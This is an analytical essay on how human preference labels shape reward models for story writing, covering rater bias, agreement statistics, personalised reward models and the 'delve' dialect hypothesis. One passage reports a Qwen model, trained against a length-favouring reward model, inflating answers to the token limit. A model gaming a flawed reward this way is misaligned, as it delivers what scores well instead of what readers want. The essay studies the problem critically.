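Raters who do not read closely may favour familiar phrasing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines typicality bias as annotators' systematic preference for familiar text over novel alternatives. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2025 work on the Verbalized Sampling method. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favour answers that are more probable under a language model before any preference training, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicts these annotators' choices perfectly will reproduce this bias, and more labels won't remove it.

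Reinforcement learning turns a mild preference for the familiar into a strong one. Suppose this preference adds α × log(starting probability) to a story's score, on top of a part q that reflects quality. Putting that score into the formula for the best possible writing model gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q / β)

where β is again the price of drifting from the starting model. Take two equally good stories, one of them three times as likely as the other at the start. If α is 0.2, raters choose the more familiar story 55% of the time, which few people would notice in the data. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and training makes the familiar story 27 times as likely as the other. Without the bias it would have stayed three times as likely.

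Verbalized Sampling works around this after training. A user asks the model for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This brings back some variety without retraining, but the labels and the reward model remain biased.

Raters may also judge a story by who they think wrote it, and they are often wrong about that. In Yang and colleagues' two main comparisons, workers took 80% to 83% of the Re3 stories for human work. Synced (2021), a technology news site, reports that Clark and colleagues tried three ways of training Mechanical Turk workers to spot machine-written text, and none significantly improved their performance. In four of Yang and colleagues' five comparisons of Re3 with simpler or cut-down systems, the system whose stories more workers found interesting also had its stories taken for human more often. Prejudice against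 machine writing could explain this pattern, but so could better writing that makes stories both more interesting and more likely to pass for human. Researchers usually hide the author's identity, but raters can still guess it and judge by their guess.

### How a reward model inherits a cue

When raters who skim all rely on the same cue, such as length, they can cause a reward model to score the worse text higher. In a hypothetical pair where the shorter story is better, careful raters choose it 75% of the time, while skimmers choose the longer story 80% of the time regardless of quality. If skimmers supply 30% of the labels, the shorter story still wins 58.5% of the votes. If they supply more than about 45%, the longer story wins, and a reward model that fits the labels well will score it higher. If the same people clicked at random instead, they would move the vote towards 50%, which would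 weaken the preference for the shorter story but not reverse it.

Two of these skimmers agree on 68% of pairs, because both usually pick the longer story, while two careful raters agree on 62.5%. A developer who kept the raters with the highest agreement would therefore keep the skimmers.

One of the reward models Li and colleagues used, GRM-LLaMA-3B, had such a preference. It had learned from 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. When they used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended questions and instructions, the reward rose with the length of the answers, and by the 60th training step the Qwen model was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. On test prompts its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 194 before training.

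Human readers scored the trained model's answers at 2.55 out of 5 and the untrained model's at 3.21, and often found the long answers wordy. The readers were four of the paper's own authors, who could not see which model had written each answer but were promoting a rival reward model. The published win rates are also inconsistent, because the trained model loses to the untrained one on each of the three sets of prompts but comes out ahead overall. The growth in length doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, however, and it shows that the reward model favored longer answers.

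*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a draft by Liang, Li and colleagues from the same group, includes a case in which one answer was plainly too long. The prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save *The Exorcist*. One answer made the appeal in 58 words. The other ran to 688 and questioned whether a work of fiction could need saving. People rated the short answer 4 out of 5 and the long one 1, but the reward model GRM-LLaMA-3B scored the long one higher, at 0.37 to 0.22.

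The researchers had used the function σ to map the raw scores to the range from 0 to 1. Undoing this gives a gap of 0.73 between the two answers' raw scores, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 68% of readers would prefer the answer ten times over the length limit. If both answers started out equally likely and β were 0.2, training on the raw scores would make the long answer 39 times as likely as the short one.

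The source of GRM-LLaMA-3B's preference for length is less clear. It probably came from the preference pairs, but Li and colleagues didn't examine how anyone had read them, and careful readers may also prefer a longer answer when the extra words are useful. A reward model can learn from thousands of such cases that longer is usually better, then apply that rule to a prompt with a word limit.

### Verdicts from a chatbot

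A rater who wants to save time can also paste both stories into a chatbot and submit its choice. The developer then pays a human wage for a model's label, without knowing which model produced it or what prompt the rater used.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the answers. It gave the long-winded model 3.99 and the untrained model 3.59, the reverse of the human order. If the annotators had pasted their work into GPT-4, their labels would have rewarded the long-windedness that the researchers were trying to detect. Newer models may favor length less, but any preference they do have will affect every label they supply.

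Verdicts pasted from a chatbot are also hard to detect with the usual agreement statistics. Three raters who consult the same chatbot will agree far more often than three people who read the stories, and high agreement is usually taken as a sign of good labels. Hiring only experts doesn't prevent pasting, because an expert on a flat fee saves just as much time by doing it.

### What the safeguards miss

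The standard protection against careless rating is an attention check, a question or instruction that anyone paying attention will get right. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) included one in every story-rating task and threw out responses that failed it. This removes people who click without looking at the screen, but someone who reads the questions and skims the story will usually pass. A question about the plot is harder to pass, but a rater can search the text for the answer or ask a chatbot.

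A good record on Mechanical Turk is even weaker evidence that a worker reads closely. Karpinska and colleagues first required workers to have an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. When they raised the requirement to 99% and 10,000 tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from workers with median times under 40 seconds. Employers there seldom reject work, so by one estimate 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more.

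Minimum times per task fail if they rely on the platform's timer, since a worker can open ten tasks in ten tabs and wait. Gaps between submissions are more reliable and can be calculated from the start and end times, but they still don't distinguish reading from time spent on something else. A strict minimum also penalises fast readers, and a rater who knows the limit only has to wait until it has passed.

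Writing reasons takes more effort. Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators write their own feedback on each story before seeing a model's, partly to make them read carefully. The stories were short enough to make this practical. A rater given a novel could read ten pages and write a plausible paragraph about voice and atmosphere, or have a chatbot write it. Writing reasons also doesn't make raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15 when the annotators judged whether a story that a model had called perfect really was.

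In the same project, Rashkin and colleagues tested the models' feedback on stories they had damaged by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the text into German and back ten times. A developer could supply the missing answer key in a similar way, by adding pairs to a rater's work that each contain an original story and a version with its scenes out of order. Given five such pairs, someone who clicks at random would choose the original in all five only 3% of the time, so a handful of planted pairs can replace dozens of ordinary double readings. But each pair still requires a full reading, and a rater who spots muddled scenes may have no opinion on whether the ending is good.

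Matching the two texts for length keeps raters from judging by length. Karpinska and colleagues cut both human and machine stories to at most 150 words, so workers could not simply choose the longer page. But the cut removed the endings of many stories, and workers could still judge by fluency, familiar phrasing and guesses about authorship. If every pair used for training has equal lengths, a reward model also learns nothing from the labels about how long a story should be, and the writing model can exploit whatever length preference the reward model happens to have. It works better to use a mix of pairs in which the longer text is the better one about half the time, but someone has to read the stories first to build it.

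Akoury and colleagues avoided most of these problems by going to people who already wanted to read. The STORIUM writers knew the story because they were writing it, and they could delete any suggestion they didn't like. The writers kept little of what the models wrote. Nine of the ten interviewed said relevance most needed improvement, although the paid workers had scored it generously. Collecting about 200 ratings for each version took three months.

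## When readers disagree: error, expertise and personal taste

Better pay and attention checks can get raters to read, but careful readers still disagree. When two people choose different stories from the same pair, one may have made a mistake because she was tired or mixed up the two texts. One may be more skilled and have noticed a plot hole that the other missed. Or they may like different things and would make the same choices again next month. The labels look the same in all three cases, but a developer wants to average out mistakes and give skilled readers more weight, and has no reason to correct differences in taste.

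### Telling the causes apart

Suppose 75% of readers choose story A over story B. All of them might prefer A but have a 25% chance of choosing B by mistake each time they are asked. Or three-quarters might firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Two randomly chosen readers would agree 62.5% of the time in either case, so distinguishing the cases requires asking the same readers again. In the first case, readers would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time, while in the second they would always repeat it.

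More generally, let p be one reader's probability of choosing A. Averaged over readers,

self-agreement − agreement between readers = 2 × variance of p

If readers are interchangeable, the variance between them is zero, and two readers agree as often as one reader agrees with herself on a second reading. Any gap between these two rates reflects lasting differences between readers. The comparison works only if a reader judges afresh the second time instead of remembering her first answer, so the developer has to leave some time between the two readings.

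Lasting differences can come from skill as well as taste. A careful reader and one who always guesses will also keep disagreeing. Planted pairs, in which one story has its scenes out of order, help tell the two causes apart because an unskilled reader fails them and a skilled reader with unusual tastes passes. Consistent blind spots are harder to classify. A reader new to fiction may enjoy a phrase that an editor has seen many times. If the reader changes her mind once the editor points this out, the difference was probably one of skill, but if she still likes the phrase, it is hard to call her wrong.

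Repeat readings are affordable for stories. At $25 an hour, having 100 readers each judge 20 pairs of 2,000-word stories a second time costs about $16,000, compared with $1.2 million for 50,000 first-time labels. The same repeat readings would cost about $620,000 for novels.

Recording who gave each label costs almost nothing. If several raters judge the same pairs, and each judges many, a developer can check whether the same people consistently agree with each other. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how many labels it takes to recognise an annotator. Four annotators judged how pairs of sentences related to each other and explained each judgement. A classifier that saw one judgement and its explanation, with the content of the sentences partly removed, identified the annotator 57.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. With the average of 50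 judgements by one person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Some of this accuracy reflects how people write explanations rather than how they judge, and the annotators did not compare stories. But the result suggests that a handful of labels per person is too few to reveal a stable pattern.

Grouping raters by how often they agree can mislead. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven annotators decided whether online comments counted as stories, with a kappa of 0.40. The researchers then sorted the annotators into two groups by pairwise agreement, and kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. The researchers took this as a sign that the groups had different perspectives on what a story is. But sorting by agreement would raise kappa somewhat even if everyone were guessing, because it puts together people who happened to agree. The groups would be more convincing if agreement within them were also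 higher on a new set of comments.

Many preference datasets don't allow even this check. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a project that collected new labels for an existing dataset and found an alpha of 0.25. The researchers could not compare this with agreement in the original dataset because each item there had only one annotator. The Reddit votes behind LitBench are totals that don't show who preferred which story. A developer who uses three paid raters loses the same information if they keep only the majority's choice.

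### How often readers of stories agree

In the study by Motwani and colleagues, each pair of the three professional annotators chose the same story between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time, and kappa across all three was 0.548. The annotators showed no significant preference for longer stories, so a shared liking for length is unlikely to explain the agreement.

Readers can disagree almost completely about which story is better when the stories are close in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of stories of 400 to 600 words, testing the newer models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 against GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Two readers chose the same story 53.8% of the time, and alpha was 0.07. Earlier raters using the same criteria had an alpha of about 0.72 on stories that differed more in quality. Those raters scored stories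 instead of choosing between two, so the closeness in quality may not explain the whole drop.

Random error explains only part of the low figure. One undergraduate chose the newer model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 36.7%. If all seven had shared the group's average of 55%, chance would seldom have put anyone below 42% or above 68%. The study doesn't show whether these readers differed in taste or in skill, and hurried reading may have contributed. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds a pair. Reading two such stories takes at least three minutes at the average speed for fiction, so the fastest reader probably skimmed.

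Training in writing seems to raise agreement among readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had two groups compare short literary excerpts by people and by language models. The groups were 28 writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, the usual advanced degree in creative writing in the United States, and 516 college-educated general readers. The models wrote either from a prompt alone or after fine-tuning (further training) on one author's complete works.

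| Raters | What they compared | Agreement on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Three professionals, Motwani and colleagues | One model before and after training | 77–85% of pairs, kappa 0.55 |
| MFA-trained readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Human and prompted AI excerpts | Kappa 0.41 |
| MFA-trained readers, same study | Human and fine-tuned AI excerpts | Kappa 0.67 |
| General readers, same study | Human and prompted AI excerpts | Kappa 0.08 |
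| General readers, same study | Human and fine-tuned AI excerpts | Kappa 0.12 |
| Seven undergraduates, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Closely matched AI stories | 54% of pairs, alpha 0.07 |

Agreement also depends on the question readers are asked. Whether a narrator is lying is closer to a question of fact than whether a character is well developed. In figures collected in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), experts who classified unreliable narrators reached a kappa of 0.72, while readers who rated the suspense of individual sentences reached an alpha of 0.52 to 0.57. Experts who applied a set of craft tests to 48 stories reached only 0.27.

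Small differences between such figures don't mean much. For example, Motwani and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.6 from a 2023 study by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, but *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) gives 0.48 for the same study.

### Why lay readers sometimes prefer machine writing

Marco and colleagues set out to explain why readers prefer machine writing to human writing in some studies and clearly do not in others. One of their examples is a 2024 paper on poetry by Porter and Machery, in which ordinary readers rated AI poems above those of famous poets, including Shakespeare. Literary experts in other studies preferred human work. Marco and colleagues suspected that much of the conflict came from differences between the readers, and tested this on five public datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in total.

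| Texts | Readers | How machine texts fared |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words, half from public film databases and half by a small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | Preferred 57.6% of the time |
| 1,056 stories from short prompts, 96 of them human | 10 Mechanical Turk workers | Scored lower than human stories on all criteria |
| 65 stories about a fight between a comic hero and a pterodactyl, 5 of them human | 10 creative writing students | Preferred 23.0% of the time |
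| 180 film synopses of about 600 words by the novelist Patricio Pron or GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | Preferred 13.1% of the time |
| 48 stories from *The New Yorker* or three language models | 7 critics and writers | Preferred 2.2% of the time |

They calculated 17 features for each text. Some describe the prose, such as sentence length, depth of subordinate clauses, vocabulary, reading difficulty and the number of different rhetorical devices. "Sentence rhythm" measures how much sentence length varies. Others describe emotion, including how positive a text is on average and how widely its mood varies. Others cover coherence and themes, such as how similar each sentence is to the next and how evenly a text covers several themes. The last feature measures how well a language model can predict the words.

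They then modelled each reader separately. They added up the scores a reader had given each text, rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1 so that strict and generous readers were comparable, and formed pairs of texts, dropping ties. If a critic gave one story 30 points and another 22, the training example was the difference between the two stories on each of the 17 features, with the first story marked as the winner. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict that reader's choices from these differences. It outperformed logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. This suggests that features matter in combination. For example, a reader might accept long sentences only in an easy text.

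Each forest also shows how much each feature helped predict the reader's choices. Marco and colleagues used these 17 numbers as a profile of the reader's taste and clustered the profiles into two groups, without using information about who was an expert. Most business students and Mechanical Turk workers fell into one group, and most critics and professional writers into the other. The creative writing students were split between them.

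The profiles show which features matter to a reader but not whether the reader wants more or less of them, so the researchers also looked at the texts each group liked. Sentence structure, vocabulary and reading difficulty mattered a lot to the mostly lay group. The machine synopses that the business students liked had longer, more deeply nested sentences than the human ones but were easier to read on a standard index. The mostly expert group gave more weight to themes, varied rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotion. Sentence length, counted in words and punctuation marks, varied more in Pron's synopses than in GPT-4's, with a standard deviation of 24 against 17. Pron's synopses also had a much less positive average sentiment (0.05 against 0.78), and each sentence was less similar to the next. The smoothness of GPT-4's version may please a reader who wants an accessible text but seem flat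 to a critic.

Comparisons across the five datasets can't show that expertise caused the difference, because lay readers and experts read different texts. The business students compared a small model's synopses with ordinary database synopses, and the critics compared GPT-4's writing with an established novelist's. A literary expert might also have preferred the machine synopses to the database ones. The choice of models also affects the results. In the pterodactyl stories, GPT-4 outscored the human writers on most criteria, but the dataset included eleven other models, many of them weaker, and the overall preference for machine texts was only 23%.

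The profiles may partly reflect the texts rather than the readers. An 80-word synopsis has little room for mood swings, so they will rarely improve the predictions of a forest trained on synopses, whatever the reader enjoys in a novel. The vocabulary measure also looks faulty, because several published averages are negative, including those for the business students' synopses, and its formula can't produce a negative number. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes and that their results may not extend to long fiction.

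Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided the main problem by showing the same kinds of excerpts to both groups. MFA-trained writers and the models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. Readers saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the works of 30 of the authors and repeated the comparison.

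They report most results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they were. MFA-trained readers had an odds ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted AI text, and the researchers describe preferences of this size as six- to eightfold. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. Taking the square root gives shares that match the probabilities they publish for fine-tuned text:

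| AI excerpts chosen for | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 27% | 57% |
| Closeness to the author's style, prompted AI | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

Random clicking can't explain general readers' preference for prompted AI text, but skimming could, if they chose whichever excerpt seemed more fluent at a glance.

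The experts, who had MFA training, were reacting to something that software could also detect. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly it flagged a prompted excerpt, the less often the experts chose it, while general readers' choices depended much less on this. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link among the experts, so most of the link remains unexplained. Once fine-tuning had removed the usual signs of machine writing, the experts preferred the AI excerpts by a modest margin. They therefore had no fixed preference for human authors, at least in 450-word excerpts, which are too short to judge a plot.

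### How training amplifies a majority

Suppose 60% of readers prefer style X and 40% prefer style Y, on every prompt. A reward model that fits their labels perfectly will score X higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The best possible writing model multiplies the starting odds of X against Y by exp(0.405 / β), where β is again the price of drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 58. If the two styles were equally likely at first, 98% of the outputs now use X. For any majority share p and equal starting odds, the rule is

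odds of X after training = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

| Readers who prefer X | Outputs in style X at β = 1 | At β = 0.2 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | 99.98% |

The result still depends on how often the starting model used X. A 60% majority at β = 0.1 would raise the share of stories using X from 10% to 87%, or from 1% to 37%. Real training may also stop well short of the best possible solution.

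Majority voting pushes the result further before training even begins. If three raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the winner, X wins with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

The reward model now learns from data in which X wins 65% of the time. The gap grows from 0.405 to 0.61, and at β = 0.1 only about one output in 450 uses Y. Keeping all three votes as separate labels would have left the gap at 0.405.

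Whether a model is wrong to write X 98% of the time depends on why 40% of readers chose Y. If everyone really prefers X and the Y labels are mistakes, the model is right to disregard them. If the 40% consistently prefer Y, the model gives them the version they like less almost every time.

Even when the difference is one of taste, a developer who must give one story to an unknown reader has good reason to choose X. Always writing X pleases 60% of readers, whereas a model that wrote X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time would please only 52%. The loss of Y is clearer when a reader who likes it asks for more drafts. Ten drafts from the 60:40 model would almost certainly include at least one in style Y, but ten from the trained model would include one only 16% of the time.

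### Is there a common standard to learn?

The essayist Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, complains that "preference learning" captures hardly any preferences. He argues that researchers predict what most people will choose and dismiss the rest as noise. He points to the work on DPO by Rafailov and colleagues, who found that people disagreed about simple summaries up to 35% of the time. He says they took this as a reason to let language models stand in for human raters, when it should have made them question whether there was one human preference to model. Gwern accepts sentimental films and popular kitsch as such, but he objects to models that can produce nothing else.

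A commenter who debated this with Gwern thought the problem was easier to solve. The commenter argued that people broadly agree about which prose is good and which is dreadful, so a developer could hire professional editors or literary talent scouts and train on their judgements. The commenter accepted that finer points of taste vary and that nobody should optimise a single aesthetic too hard. Gwern replied that there is no single literary quality to learn, and that a better panel only changes whose average taste the model is trained on. In his view, a panel avoids this problem only if its sole member is the person who will read the text.

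The commenter's claim about dreadful prose is well supported. Raters agreed strongly when stories differed a lot in quality, and Marco and colleagues report that experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of the sets that compared it with three machine stories. Expert and lay tastes also overlap, since fine-tuning raised the AI's share of quality votes among both the MFA-trained and the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. Outside fiction, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user's stated needs. Models given no information about the user still chose correctly 70% to 75% of the time, because many people want the same things, such as a clear structure and useful advice. Gwern's claim that there is no common quality to learn is too strong.

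His argument is much better supported for close calls, which soon make up most of training. Once a model writes competently, the reward model has to choose between several decent stories written by that same model. The undergraduates who compared closely matched stories agreed with each other barely more often than chance, and their preferences differed by more than chance would explain. A reward model fitted to their pooled labels would learn a slight average preference, which training could then turn into a near-uniform style.

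Hiring editors would change the labels substantially, since MFA-trained readers chose the prompted AI excerpts about half as often as general readers did. It is less clear whether the editors' judgement would be better or just different. The experts agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, which may be because they saw flaws that others missed. But most of them came from leading American programmes, so they might also have agreed because they had learned to like the same kind of prose. Readers from elsewhere may have different standards. The cliché result is evidence of skill, but only for the small part of the preference that clichés account for.

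Labels from editors therefore look worth buying to teach a model what to avoid. They help much less in choosing between a spare story and an ornate one when both are well made. If 60% of editors preferred the spare story, training at β = 0.1 would suppress ornate prose as thoroughly as it would with the same split among lay raters.

### Separate reward models for separate readers

A rater-specific reward model learns a score r(prompt, story, reader) instead of r(prompt, story), so the same story can score highly for one reader and poorly for another. The Bradley-Terry model stays the same, but the reward model no longer has to apply the majority's taste to every reader.

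The most direct way to model individual readers is to train a separate model for each person. *TIGER* (2026) does this for judgements of research ideas, using five copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on one "researcher's" ratings and rankings. One of the five is called Haiku, which is also the name of an Anthropic model, so the raters may not all be people.

This approach needs too many labels from human readers of fiction. If a personal model needed the 2,000 or so comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models did, one reader would spend over 650 hours comparing pairs of 2,000-word stories, at a cost of about $16,000. A shared model can get its 2,000 labels from 2,000 people, but a personal model begins with no labels from its reader, which *PerSPL* (2026) identifies as the central difficulty for this kind of model.

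Developers can reduce the number of labels they need from each reader by learning most of the model from everyone's labels and only a small correction from each person's. Suppose there were two known types of reader, and that on certain pairs of stories one type chose A 70% of the time and the other 30%. A new reader's majority choice over 15 such pairs would identify her type 95% of the time. That takes about five hours of reading, or $120, which is feasible for a paid rater but a lot to ask of someone who just wants a story. Real tastes probably don't fall into two types, and telling more types apart requires more labels.

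Several recent methods try to get by with less:

- *PerSPL* adds a shared pool of texts that nobody has labelled. The model guesses how each user would judge them and trains on those guesses along with the user's real labels, so an early misreading of someone's taste could reinforce itself.
- *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a generative reward model. It reads a user's past choices, writes out the criteria that seem to explain them, gives each a percentage weight and then scores new texts.
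- *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports good results for a model trained with a single example of each person's preferences, though one story could hardly show whether someone likes slow novels.
- *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses no preference labels at all, only a profile of the user's content, such as past reviews. On three sets of reviews it matched the strongest of the methods it was compared with that do need labels from each user.

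The last result depends on the researchers' choice to measure success by word overlap with a reference text. That measure suits a tool that imitates how someone writes, but it may not show what they like to read, since a person who writes blunt two-line reviews may love long, ornate novels.

Personal models are also more sensitive to labeling mistakes. A model trained on 50 choices by one person has few other choices to offset a careless one. If she skimmed the longer stories and picked the shorter ones as a result, the model will learn that she dislikes length.

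## How a rater's language and culture shape the preferred style

Readers who learned English from similar textbooks, and from teachers who praised and punished the same things, tend to prefer some of the same sentences. Because developers hire raters in particular countries, they can end up with thousands of labels that reflect one group's habits. A reward model trained on those labels can't distinguish the habits from quality, and the writing model then reproduces them for readers everywhere.

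### From hiring to house style

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), gave an unusually detailed account of the raters OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the contractors who did not respond may have been quite different.

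Much less information is public about later models. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, accuse all the major companies of obscuring how they collect human feedback. Job advertisements give some idea of where the work goes. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes hundreds, sometimes thousands, of LinkedIn postings in South Africa for "AI tutors" and similar jobs. The journalists Arends and Cleary report that Mindrift had posted more than 5,770 jobs under only 238 titles, one of them for a freelance English editor. Repeated postings don't reliably show how many people a company hires, and they don't show which raters judge fiction.

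A rater in Lagos or Manila may have a degree and write excellent English that still differs from an American reader's. Chooi (2026) writes in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* that most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home, and that formal English there is a sign of education. Suppose a daughter in a story refuses her father's money, saying "I cannot accept this" in one version and "I can't take this" in the other. Both readers may understand the scene correctly, but a rater whose teachers marked down contractions may find the second version careless, while a reader in Ohio may find the first stiff.

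A rater's label may not reflect her own English, however, because she also has to follow guidelines. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, cites a 2022 study in which annotators in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms of language and culture. Because her next assignment may depend on passing the quality check, a rater who enjoys ornate prose will probably mark it down if the guidelines prohibit it, and her label will then reflect the taste of whoever wrote them.

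*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the guidelines given to raters of English and Chinese creative writing. Raters had to consider whether a text sacrificed fluency to ornate or complex sentences, and whether a story showed events through action and dialogue instead of telling the reader about them. Many writing teachers would approve of both rules, but many good novels break them. A storyteller who comments on the action and addresses the audience directly would be at a disadvantage under these rules, even with raters who grew up on such stories.

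Once training has set a model's default style, asking for another doesn't always work. Ugwuanyi describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT-4 for an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The abstract exaggerated the features of that variety and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with its own grammar. Another linguist found that ChatGPT often went back to American English after he had told it to use British English. Each is a single observation, but they count somewhat against the popular idea that Nigerian raters taught ChatGPT to write like them.

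### The "delve" hypothesis

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham posted that he had received an email containing the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots. Nine days later, Alex Hern of *The Guardian* suggested that ChatGPT had picked up the word from its trainers. According to Willison's (2024) summary, Hern argued that companies like OpenAI send feedback work to countries such as Nigeria, which have excellent English and low wages. Hern also claimed that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States.

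Raters' English can explain a model's frequent use of "delve" only if the word is more common in that English than in other varieties, the raters favour texts that contain it, and training passes that preference on to the model. The explanation also requires that raters hired elsewhere would not have shown the same preference.

Evidence on the vocabulary is mixed and mostly thin. In a collection of online news, Ugwuanyi found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused in scientific abstracts and whose use by scientists had recently jumped. These words were not especially common in any variety of English in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many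 countries. But most of the samples contain only about a million words. In medical abstracts from 2020, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words. At that rate, a sample of that size might contain it once or not at all.

Chooi's count, by contrast, found "delve" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in American English. Some form of the word appeared in five pairs of neighbouring words in about 400,000 words of Nigerian English, and in 22 of some seven million pairs in the American sample. But each use of a word normally belongs to two pairs, so the Nigerian figure may represent as few as three uses. None of these collections focuses on business English, the subject of Hern's claim, so they leave the claim unsupported but do not refute it.

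Juzek and Ward have tested the raters' preferences twice. For their 2024 paper, they showed 201 people in India pairs of short abstracts, one with several overused words and one without. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, about 58% chose the abstract without the overused words. For the other pairs, about 52% chose the abstract with them, which was indistinguishable from an even split. The researchers suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. If so, researchers can no longer replicate the judgements raters made before the word became notorious.

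Their 2025 experiment therefore left out "delve" and 20 other well-known examples. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. One was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the other had further training that included human preferences. The version with further training used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The researchers then took pairs of abstracts on the same topic, each roughly 105 words long, one with many of the words whose use had grown and one with few.

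The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, and excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This was statistically significant in a chi-square test on the 4,039 ratings (p < 0.01), but the test assumes that the ratings are independent, and each person gave up to 20. A second analysis, which accounted for repeated ratings by the same people and of the same pairs, also gave 52.4%. The researchers report this as highly significant (z = 33.2), but that z compares 52.4% with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

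A slight preference is plausible but uncertain. If real, it is large enough to matter, because training at β = 0.1 would turn a 52.4% preference for one of two equally likely versions into a 72% share for that version. The experiment had no comparison group from countries such as Britain or the United States, so it doesn't show that the preference is specific to the regions where the researchers recruited.

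Chooi looked for the raters' influence in the models themselves. Scale AI closed its labelling platform Remotasks to Nigerian workers between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared the word pairs in each model's output with those in Nigerian and American texts, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For each model he calculated

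lean towards Nigerian English = distance from US English − distance from Nigerian English

before and after the training that includes human feedback. The two base models leaned about equally. Training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Trained Llama 2 models also used fewer contractions, which fits the formal register that Nigerian schools teach.

The design is ingenious, but it depends on an inference that Meta used Nigerian raters for one model and not for the other. The two models also differed in other parts of their training, as Chooi acknowledges, and the two collections of human text may differ in more than nationality. The Nigerian collection contains only writing, and the word pairs that linked Llama 3.1 to American English included "do you", "i was" and "trying to", which are typical of conversation anywhere. "Delve" also fits the theory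 badly, because the trained Llama 3.1, which had supposedly lost its Nigerian raters, used it more than the trained Llama 2, at 49 against 31 word pairs per million. These rates come from only 12 and 7 word pairs, and Chooi draws no conclusion from them.

Other explanations don't depend on a national variety of English. Juzek and Ward point out that raters tend to be young and that almost all the overused words were becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared, so models may have sped up a change already under way. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also take a scholarly-sounding word as a sign of quality, in which case hurried American raters would have produced much the same labels. One person who replied to Graham suggested that people who learn English mainly from books use "written-first" words, and such learners live in much of the world.

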